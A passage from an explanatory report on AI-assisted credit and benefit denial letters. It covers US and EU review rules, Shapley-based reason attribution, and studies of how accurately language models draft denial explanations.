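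The Colorado law does not apply to most medical denials, because it exempts organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers. It also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate law on insurance algorithms.

#### What the attorney general's rules add

The August draft would require a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and, where feasible, doesn't work under the person who did. It would bar managers from influencing the result. The business would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to explain the outcome in terms of the consumer's evidence. It would also have to record who did the review, what evidence they had, and when they started and finished, so an investigator could see if a review took only a few seconds.

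The draft has a flat rule that ADMT "may not assist" in the review, which is meant to stop a lender from using one model to check another. But the statute doesn't count drafting tools as ADMT, so a language model could apparently still write the letter that tells Marsh what the human reviewer found.

One of the draft's examples weakens the rest. In it, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, and need not look at the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of the statutory test. Such a review would also miss the error if a stranger's card was in Marsh's file, because the scorecard added up her points correctly.

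She would do better to state in her request that the card isn't hers. Under the draft, a consumer's word is enough to establish an error if the business got the data from somewhere else and has no documents supporting that data. A lender might reply that the credit report is such a document.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on the 26th. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber mainly objects to the revised draft's presumption that software output about an individual influenced a decision if the person deciding saw the output and the decision matched it. A business can rebut this presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

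The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A loan officer who studies the file and reaches the same answer as the software has done nothing wrong, and this will happen more often as the software improves. That is a fair point about any single case. But the lender has the records and the applicant doesn't, so it seems reasonable to make the lender show that its officer did more than agree. Without the presumption, a business could describe any automatic approval of the software's answer as independent judgment.

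The Chamber also wants the state to confirm that tools applying fixed cut-offs aren't covered. Depending on the wording, that could exempt a scorecard with a pass mark of 95, the kind of tool many lenders use to make decisions. SIFMA, a securities industry group, asked in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026) for a standard based on human involvement and for closer alignment with federal notices. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups instead urged the state to strengthen the rules.

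The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page confirms that the law requires final rules before 1 January 2027.

#### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so consumers can't sue under it. Until 2030, a business generally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

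A court order may delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department later joined the case, according to the training company AI CERTs. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while xAI sought a preliminary injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* quotes the court's order, which also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The order bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction. On that wording, a lender that ignored the law during the pause could not face enforcement for those violations later.

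*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. Crenshaw adds that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The legal right to human review will therefore begin in January, but a lender that refuses a review will face little risk of enforcement at first.

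### California's test of human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's but use human review differently, because they apply only if software replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), for a decision to count as having human involvement, a person must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it alongside whatever else is relevant, and have the power to decide differently.

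A business that meets this test before each decision is outside the rules. One that doesn't must generally let consumers opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules therefore give companies a reason to involve people before a decision is made, while Colorado's statute gives consumers a reviewer afterwards. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Colorado's revised draft would let a business use a genuine independent review to show that the software didn't influence the outcome.

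Neither approach requires anyone to read the letter. A loan officer could carefully analyse Marsh's score and credit report, refuse the loan, and leave the drafting to software without losing the exemption.

The California rules will affect few of the notices discussed here. Their list of covered decisions omits insurance, and they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds. The privacy law they implement also exempts much of the personal information that lenders and credit bureaus handle under federal law.

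### European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's consent, but in both cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

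Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who agrees with everything. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and that person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the *SCHUFA* case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a German credit bureau had supplied a score to a bank, which refused a loan. The bureau argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer nearly always follows the score.

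*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) is more relevant to what a letter contains. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the customer asked how the check worked. The court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a technical description of every step is enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough.

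That suggestion goes further than ECOA, under which a lender can give Marsh its reasons without telling her what would have got her the loan. It also gives European lenders more use for a language model, since this kind of explanation has to be written in full sentences. But the explanation must describe what the software actually did, and a fluent but inaccurate account would breach the rule. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

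Member states have had to apply the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers ask for human intervention if a lender's assessment of them "involves" automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the borrower about any automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

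"Involves" covers much more than "solely". A lender can't avoid the directive by having a person take part in the decision, which removes much of the argument over whether that person's role was genuine. The directive also has no exception for reviews that would be commercially unreasonable but, like Colorado's law, it requires a review only on request.

### Guidance for banks on model risk

US bank supervisors have long expected banks to test the models they rely on. Their 2011 guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to find fault with a model and influential enough to get it changed. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a revised version.

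The revised guidance covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, so a bank should test the model it uses to refuse loans. It excludes AI agents and generative AI, including models that draft notices, because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks still have to manage the risks of drafting models under their general duties, but they have less guidance on how to do so.

Even the old guidance wouldn't have required anyone to read letters. It covered validating a model as a whole, and guidance of this kind isn't binding law. Its loss matters more for testing before launch, because a bank that followed it for a drafting model would have had someone outside the development team try to make the model state wrong reasons. That is probably a better use of an expert's time than reading finished letters.

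### Who must review, and when

Of these rules, only those on lawyers' letters and medical denials require a person to act before the consumer receives a notice. The rule on lawyers' letters is also the only one that makes the review depend on what the letter implies.

| Source of the rule | Who reviews | When | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Nobody is required to | – | The notice must be accurate; the error defence needs reasonable procedures |
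| Debt collection law, ordinary letters | Nobody is required to | – | The bona fide error defence needs reasonable procedures |
| Debt collection law, lawyers' letters | The lawyer the letter appears to come from | Before sending, unless a clear disclaimer states that no lawyer reviewed the account | Professional judgment about the individual debt |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent clinician | Before a medical-necessity denial | Considers the doctor's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances |
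| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other suitable health professional | Before a medical-necessity denial | Expertise appropriate to the treatment |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A trained person who can override the decision | After the consumer asks, if commercially reasonable | Four-part test, including primary evidence and no defaulting to the output |
| California's automated decision rules | A person who can interpret the output and change the decision | Before the decision, to stay outside the rules, or on appeal | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
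| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority and competence | On request, after a solely automated decision | More than a token gesture |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | A person at the lender | On request, if the assessment involved automated processing | Explanation, a chance to respond and a review of the decision |
| 2026 model-risk guidance | Independent experts within the bank | Before and during use of a decision model | Tests the model; doesn't cover generative AI |

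## Why a model's true reason is hard to state

None of these review rules specifies how to work out a model's reasons, so a reviewer checking a denial letter has to rely on whatever method the lender uses. Even for a plain scorecard, the CFPB accepts two methods that can rank the same applicant's reasons differently. Complex decision models add another difficulty because the effect of one fact depends on another. When two facts hurt an application mainly in combination, there is more than one defensible way to divide the effect between them.

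### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for splitting a team's winnings among its players. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapts the rule to credit denials. This is the Wells Fargo method mentioned earlier. The players are the factors in the application, and the winnings are the difference in predicted risk between the refused applicant and an approved applicant chosen as the baseline.

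The calculation starts with the baseline's details and changes them to the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, recording how much the risk rises at each step. The order matters if the factors interact, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. For factor $i$ out of $n$ factors, the result is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

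Here $N$ is the set of all factors, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. The factors' results always add up to the whole gap.

Suppose a lender's model looks at only two things and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.09.

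| High card utilisation | Short credit history | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | Deny |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | Deny |

Nina Costa has both problems, so the lender refuses her. The first comparison is with someone who has neither, and the gap is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

- If utilisation changes first, it adds 0.05 (from 0.05 to 0.10), and short history then adds 0.30.
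- If short history changes first, it adds 0.03 (from 0.05 to 0.08), and utilisation then adds 0.32.

Averaging the two orders gives utilisation (0.05 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.185 and short history (0.30 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.165. The two factors look almost equally important, so a letter based on this calculation would probably list both.

If the baseline is instead an approved applicant who also has a short history, the gap is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. Costa and the baseline have the same history, so changing it has no effect, whatever order the factors are changed in. Utilisation gets the full 0.32 and short history gets 0, so the letter would list only one reason.

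Both calculations are correct. If Costa lowers her utilisation, her risk falls to 0.08 and she gets the loan. If she only waits for a longer credit history, her risk falls to 0.10 and the lender refuses her again. A letter listing both reasons could therefore lead her to wait several years and still be refused. The one-reason letter is better advice, although it leaves out a fact that quadruples her risk, from 0.10 to 0.40.

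SHAP usually averages over a population instead of using one person as the baseline, but the result still depends on who is in the population.

### How much the baseline matters

Nair and colleagues write that their method works with any reference point. They say it is common to use a profile with values at or near the maximum on each factor, but suggest that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. A lender could also use the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant. The applicant would then learn the smallest change needed, but the reference point would differ from one applicant to the next, which is harder to explain to customers.

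*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses simulated credit files to test how much the choice of comparison group matters. The paper compares each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who narrowly passed, and repeats this in five datasets. One version picks the 50 at random, and the other picks those the model sorts most similarly to the applicant. Switching between the two changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

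Because the files are simulated, the paper can also compare the fitted model with the formula that generated the defaults. Swapping one for the other changed the leading reason in only about 7% of cases, so in this test the choice of comparison group mattered much more than errors in the model.

In the paper's most pronounced case, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53% of their limits on average, so card use contributed almost nothing and delinquency was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency too, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the leading reason.

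The 32% comes from made-up applicants, and a real lender's figure could be higher or lower. Still, the result weakens the case for the baseline close to the pass mark that Shanklin and colleagues recommend, because both groups in this test came from the same narrow band of people who had barely passed.

### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

A lender could try to settle the matter by testing which explanation is most faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues examine eight published criteria for such tests. Some measure whether the stated importance of each input predicts how the model's output changes. Others measure whether removing the inputs named in the explanation changes the output a lot, or whether keeping only those inputs changes it little.

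They prove that three well-known criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- Infidelity changes the inputs, compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the real change, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the named inputs and measures how far the output falls. Lower is better, because the named inputs should be enough to support the result.
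- Comprehensiveness removes the named inputs and measures how far the output falls. Higher is better, because the result should depend on them.

The proof uses an invented model with four inputs and an output of 20, together with three explanations of that output.

| Explanation | Two inputs it ranks highest | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
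| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. One constructed example shows that such conflicts can happen, but not how often they happen with real loans.

Costa's case has a similar conflict. Against the baseline with neither problem, the Shapley value gives utilisation 0.185, but curing utilisation alone lowers her risk by 0.32. Infidelity would count that difference as an error if it tested one change at a time. An explanation could avoid the error by giving utilisation 0.32 and short history 0.30, but those add up to 0.62, so no pair of numbers can both avoid the error and add up to the 0.35 gap.

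The criteria disagree, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that this isn't because some of them measure faithfulness badly. An explanation is faithful if it makes a true claim about the model, but a list of factors doesn't specify which claim it makes. It could mean that the denial depended on these factors, that these factors alone would have caused it, or that they account for most of the gap. Someone has to choose the claim based on the explanation's purpose.

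They find that the law on denial letters and its purposes don't settle how to treat joint effects. Suppose high credit utilisation and a short credit history add 4 points of risk (on the log-odds scale that lenders often use), but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 points by itself and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points evenly, giving utilisation and history 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either utilisation or history would remove all 4 points. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

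Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would solve the problem in that example but fail in others. A model might apply a single penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, improving only one would leave the penalty in place, so each factor would score zero and the letter would mention neither.

The paper also rewrites the Wells Fargo method as a test of faithfulness and proves that the reasons the method selects always get the top score. A lender could report a perfect score without learning anything about its letters. A reviewer who sees a faithfulness score should therefore ask whether the method could have failed the test.

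### What a short list of reasons assumes

Costa's example assumes she can change one factor without changing the other. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that this is often untrue, and that explanations listing a few factors depend on four assumptions that people rarely state.

One assumption is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who learns from a letter that her income is too low might take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero. If the model also counts length of employment and the letter doesn't mention it, she could do what the letter suggests and still be rejected.

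A lender also has only its own data for comparing unlike factors. In one lender's data, $5,000 of extra income might be equivalent to a year in the same job, while in a competitor's the equivalent might be $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different reasons, and neither figure reflects how hard it would be for that person to earn more.

The remaining assumptions are that advice about credit doesn't conflict with the rest of someone's life, and that the model is stable and well behaved. Staying in a job to improve a loan application is the wrong choice for someone who needs a new job for its health insurance. A lender may retrain its model before the applicant comes back. Many lenders also set an interest rate, so a change that gets an applicant approved may not get them an affordable loan.

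Barocas and colleagues also note that a letter can't always both offer the applicant recourse and state the principal reason for the decision. A counterfactual explanation offers recourse, such as "$5,000 more income", but the principal reason may be something the applicant can't change. Giving only the easiest change could hide that a decision was based mostly on something like race, which would defeat the purpose of an anti-discrimination law.

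The lender makes all these choices and can make them in its own interest. Barocas and colleagues therefore want the law to require lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate their explanations. That seems reasonable and inexpensive. Few applicants could use the information themselves, but a regulator or an applicant's lawyer could use it to check whether another lawful method would have produced a different letter.

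### Reasons that can't reverse the decision

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measures how often the usual methods list a factor that the applicant could change to win approval. A factor's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that factor alone that would win approval. In the paper's small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would get credit by cutting the loans to two or to none, but not to one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1, and age scores 0 because nobody can change it. For Costa, utilisation would score 1 and short history 0.

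They trained models on three public lending datasets and used two methods, SHAP and LIME, to list up to four top factors for each refused applicant. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour for inputs close to the applicant's. The table shows their SHAP results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors much as a scorecard does.

| Dataset | Refused applicants who could win approval by changing one factor | Refused applicants whose SHAP list included such a factor |
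|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 53.2% |

On the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP lists contained no factor that would have reversed the denial if it alone had changed. But 59% of the applicants refused had no such factor to list. They had to change several things at once or, in 22.2% of cases, couldn't get approval at all. Among applicants who did have such a factor, SHAP listed one for just over half. Removing unchangeable factors such as age raised the share of lists with such a factor only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

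The results for XGBoost, a more complex model built from many decision trees, were similar. On the home equity data, 25.3% of applicants had a useful factor, and 17.7% of SHAP lists included one. Poor guidance therefore also occurs with models that are easy to understand.

Complex models did produce some strange advice, however. In a follow-up test with XGBoost, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month and, if only their income changed, would have been approved only by earning at least 581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a lender would be allowed to use a model in which higher income could count against an applicant. Lenders can prevent this by building the model so that it never does, and Nair and colleagues use a constraint of this sort in their demonstration.

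Responsiveness scores would make letters more useful, but they can't replace principal reasons under current law. When no change would win an applicant approval, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators instead. ECOA entitles these applicants to reasons too, and they may need them most, since an unexpected reason could reveal an error or discrimination. A lender could give the principal reasons and add a separate line on which changes would help.

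### Whether lenders should use only interpretable models

Some researchers would avoid much of this problem by banning the models that cause it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions need models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong in one case in ten, nobody can tell whether their own case is one of them.

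Rudin also rejects the idea that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, but three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted about as well on Florida data. She reports that in her work, which included financial risk, she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a model nobody could understand.

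She therefore proposes banning opaque models for certain decisions, possibly including credit scoring, when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies publish the accuracy of the best interpretable model they could build. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same general argument and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

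Defenders of complex models reply that a lender can pick one attribution method, document it and apply it to everyone. Nair and colleagues offer their method for this purpose, and O'Shaughnessy cites analysts who think many after-the-fact methods can comply with Regulation B. Rudin's point about imperfect copies applies to methods like LIME, which build a second model, but not to the baseline Shapley calculation, which runs the lender's own model. The Shapley figures for Costa are exact but incomplete, because 0.185 and 0.165 don't show that her risk jumps only when both problems are present.

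The legal wording doesn't fully support either side. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a type of model or a single method of choosing reasons, so Rudin's ban would need a new law. The withdrawn 2022 circular came closest to such a ban, but it ruled out only models whose reasons the lender couldn't identify, regardless of the models' accuracy.

The reasons must also describe factors "actually considered or scored". An interpretable model makes this easy to check. A baseline Shapley calculation also meets the requirement, because a factor that the model ignores always gets zero. Methods that build a second model to imitate the first are riskier. Rudin's example is a journalists' analysis of COMPAS that used race to mimic the tool's scores, although COMPAS itself may not use race. A lender whose explanation software worked the same way could send a letter that lists a factor its model never scored.

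Both sides have the most trouble with the word "principal". Costa's lender uses a model with four possible outputs, about as interpretable as a model can be, yet the number of reasons in her letter still depends on the baseline. Simplifying the model removes doubt about what it does, but someone still has to decide which facts mattered most.

Models that only add up points give each factor its own score, so a lender can use the CFPB's two example methods directly. A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so the lender has to argue that its method gives similar enough results. For Costa, the approved profile closest to the cut-off is the one with a risk of 0.08, so a comparison similar to the CFPB's pass-mark method would list only utilisation.

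If the lender has recorded its baseline and its rule for joint effects, a reviewer can repeat the calculation and catch a letter that doesn't follow it. But this doesn't prove that the letter is right, because the lender could have chosen a baseline to keep an embarrassing factor off the list. Changing each factor in turn and rerunning the model is a more direct test. For Costa that takes two runs, which would show that a letter listing both reasons needs a warning that a longer credit history won't be enough.

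## Tests of explanations written by language models

The test at the end of Costa's case, changing a fact and rerunning the decision, also works on explanations written by a language model. In November 2026, Arunkumar V applied a version of it to 141,750 explanations from 20 models, checking whether a person could have won approval by changing the facts an explanation cited. Often the person could not have, even though the explanation was true.

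The study used seven sets of rules. Three decide eligibility for food aid, public housing and federal student aid, and four control what people and programs may do in software systems. A program can run these rules on every possible combination of facts, so the right answer is always known. The language models received the request, the denial and the rules, and in the basic version of the test they wrote two to four sentences explaining why the request was denied. Another model then listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons. The author also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict as the model's on 95% of them.

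### True reasons that lead to a second denial

In the public housing example, the family's assets and its home each barred it from admission, but the explanation mentioned only the assets. A family that resolves the asset problem and reapplies will be denied again.

Call a set of facts an independent reason if it is enough for a denial whatever the rest of the application contains, and no smaller part of it would be enough. Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the independent reasons. Let $\Delta$ be the cited facts that the applicant could change without asking for something different, such as another type of student aid. The explanation then offers recourse if and only if

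$$\Delta\cap R_i\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,k.$$

The cited facts must include at least one fact from every independent reason for the denial. If they miss a reason, it still holds however the applicant changes the cited facts, and it is enough for a denial by itself. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts could help, the remaining facts must be enough for a denial, so they contain a reason the explanation left out entirely. There were two independent reasons to deny the family, {assets} and {home}, and the explanation cited a fact from only the first.

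A reason can also combine facts. Under the food-aid rules, a student enrolled at least half-time is ineligible if no exemption applies, and changing either fact removes that reason. In one of the software systems, every reason for a denial included the requester's role, so one true reason was enough. In the other six systems, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of denials with several reasons.

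The same rule applies to scorecards. If Paul Reyes can at best improve each of his three factors to the average for people who barely passed, each factor is an independent reason, and only a letter that names all three gives him recourse.

### How often the models failed

The study uses a measure called AUROC to report how well various checks pick out explanations that offer recourse. If one explanation that offers recourse is paired at random with one that doesn't, AUROC is the probability that the check gives the first a higher score, with ties counted as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect check gets 1.

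Checking whether the explanation gave a true reason scored 0.49 on denials with several reasons. On denials with only one reason, the same check scored 0.93 for the small open models. The check is therefore useful only when a denial has one reason. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, acting on 37% would still have left the person denied.

The five commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, offered recourse in 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons. Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) managed 23% to 70%. The averages fall as the reasons multiply:

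| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The bottom row is based on only 34 cases. The study also drew its cases evenly from the possible combinations of facts, whereas real applicants with four separate bars to public housing are probably rare. An agency that uses a leading model could therefore do better than 92%, but one that runs a small model on its own servers could still do badly on ordinary cases.

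These are errors of omission in the stated reason, and for a lender they may also be legal errors. Regulation B doesn't require recourse, but it forbids leaving out a principal reason, and a fact that would be enough for a denial by itself is hard to describe as anything but a principal reason. Arunkumar V points to a tension with the CFPB's advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, since an applicant with five independent reasons for denial would need to know all five.

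### Which instructions helped

The easiest improvement was adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the denial. It raised the success rate of all 14 open models that started below 90%, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. The commercial models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The small models also cited more facts, 4.6 on average instead of 3.3, and for 10 of the 11, a larger share of those facts was irrelevant to the denial.

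Asking the model to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference for the three models tested this way. Giving the same three models a complete list of the reasons worked best and raised their average to 95%. This supports building the letter from the decision software's own output, which an agency with written rules can produce exactly.

Even these figures overstate the models' performance, because an explanation passes the test if any change to the facts it cites would work, whether or not it suggests that change. The study also extracted the specific changes that some explanations proposed and ran the decision again with only those changes. When 13 models wrote directly to the person, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model. The same models had scored 37% to 95% on the more generous test.

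Sometimes no honest advice would help an applicant get approved. Under the public housing rules, 86% of the possible denials with several reasons include a bar that the applicant can't remove, such as lifetime registration as a sex offender. The study didn't measure whether models tell these applicants that reapplying is pointless, though a letter that did so would be useful.

### Asking a second model

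Three language models also rated samples of the explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were true, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings predicted recourse poorly (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62), and they were no better at predicting whether the explanation had named a rule that actually applied.

The judges did much better when asked whether the person would be approved after changing exactly the facts named. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B, which is about the same size as Gemma, scored only 0.67, so an agency would have to test its judge against known answers before relying on it.

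The wording of the question may matter for human reviewers too. A reviewer asked "Is this reason correct?" would approve the letter to the family in the housing example, because the stated reason is correct. To answer "If they fix this, do they get in?", the reviewer would also have to check the other rules. The study did not test the two questions on people.

### Factors that point the wrong way

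With a scoring model, a letter can also be wrong about whether a factor helped or hurt. Pratama and Tseng give the figures for their case of the applicant who wanted to borrow a full year's income, and whose risk of default the decision model put at 94%:

| Factor | Effect on risk according to the attributions | What the generated text claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | +0.330 | Nothing |
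| Renting a home | +0.118 | Raised the risk |
| Purpose of the loan (a business venture) | −0.072 | Raised the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raised the risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raised the risk |

The instructions gave the direction of each factor they supplied, so this was a drafting error. But the drafting model was Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in 2023. One case from such a small, old model is weak evidence about a lender's current software.

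Pratama and Tseng think that what the model had learned about credit in general overrode the evidence. That fits the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not the income. Most people would expect $92,000 a year to help, and the attributions showed that it did, yet the model counted it against the applicant. A small model may simply have confused the factors that helped the applicant with those that hurt.

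The same paper gives a better reason to worry about income, whose attribution took its more common direction only 53% of the time across 100 applicants. Whether income helped depended on the rest of the application, including how much the person wanted to borrow. Neither a drafting model nor a reviewer can guess the direction from experience, so both need the attribution figure for each applicant.

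### Plausible falsehoods

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives rates for newer models. Five drafting models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets. One dataset contains loan applications from 1970s Germany, and the other three cover employees and students. Each prompt supplied the three most important factors and their SHAP values.

| Drafting model | Directions correct, loan applications | Directions correct, all four datasets |
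|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

With three factors in a letter, the best score for loans means that at most six letters in 100 had a direction wrong, compared with at least 40 in 100 for GPT-4o mini. The table doesn't include the strongest commercial models in Arunkumar V's test, such as Claude Opus 5.5, so a lender that buys the best model available today might do better, though one that uses a small model to keep its data in-house might not.

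In 86% of these errors, the model presented a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. The paper calls such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described either factor correctly. A loan officer would probably find nothing odd in a draft letter that gave a critical credit history as a reason for refusal, so a quick read is a particularly poor check for this kind of error.

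Plausible but false explanations can also be more common for some groups than others, even if the model ignores who the applicant is. GPT-4o mini nearly always treated one to five years' work experience as counting against employees when it had counted in their favour. More women than men had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men. In the loan data, it always ranked the checking account as the top factor, which was correct for 65% of women and 90% of men.

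Hiding sex and age from the drafting model did not correct these errors. In one group of employees, GPT-4o mini invented facts in 20 of 38 cases without that information, compared with 6 when it had it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant gaps of this kind, mainly because they made few errors.

### Differences in content and tone

Two people can receive accurate letters and still be treated differently. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an invented example in which software rejects two equally qualified job candidates. The software recommends reconsidering one, a man with a typically white name, once he has closed a gap, but tells the other, a woman with a typically Black name, only that she doesn't meet the requirements.

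*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found milder versions of this, this time in the accurate models too. When the prompt stated an applicant's race, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's law school rejection letters to non-white applicants included a disclaimer that race had played no part, compared with 12% of those to white applicants. The 38% fell to 10% when the researchers changed only the race in the prompt to white. The letters were limited to 250 words, so a disclaimer left less space for the explanation. Letters to non-white applicants covered 15% of the less important factors when the prompt gave their race and 28% when it didn't.

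The differences in tone were smaller. Each letter received a score from −1 to 1 based on its counts of positive and negative words. GPT-4.1's letters to boys about remedial classes averaged 0.37 and its letters to girls 0.44. Stating the student's sex in the prompt caused the gap. It isn't clear that a reader would notice a difference of that size.

Withholding protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone. Only the two most accurate models showed no significant gap between groups on any measure, and only when those attributes were withheld. The study had 100 people per dataset, so it could have missed small gaps, and it used a single prompt template. Still, withholding these attributes has little downside for a lender, because a letter can list the reasons for a denial without the applicant's sex or race.

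### Drafting models that have to guess

All the models in that study had information about which factors mattered. When Geng and colleagues had models guess the factors, the guesses matched fewer than one of the decision model's top four on average.

Worked examples helped somewhat. After seeing two other borrowers with the correct rankings, GPT-4-turbo matched about two of the four factors for a simple decision model and 1.5 for a complex one, so about half the reasons in such a letter would still be wrong. Without the examples, two of the three language models did much worse than chance on the simple model, averaging about a quarter of a match when random picking would average two-thirds. Their choices evidently reflected strong assumptions about what matters in lending that conflicted with this model's ranking. Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers built that ranking,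 since the choice of baseline can change which factors rank highest.

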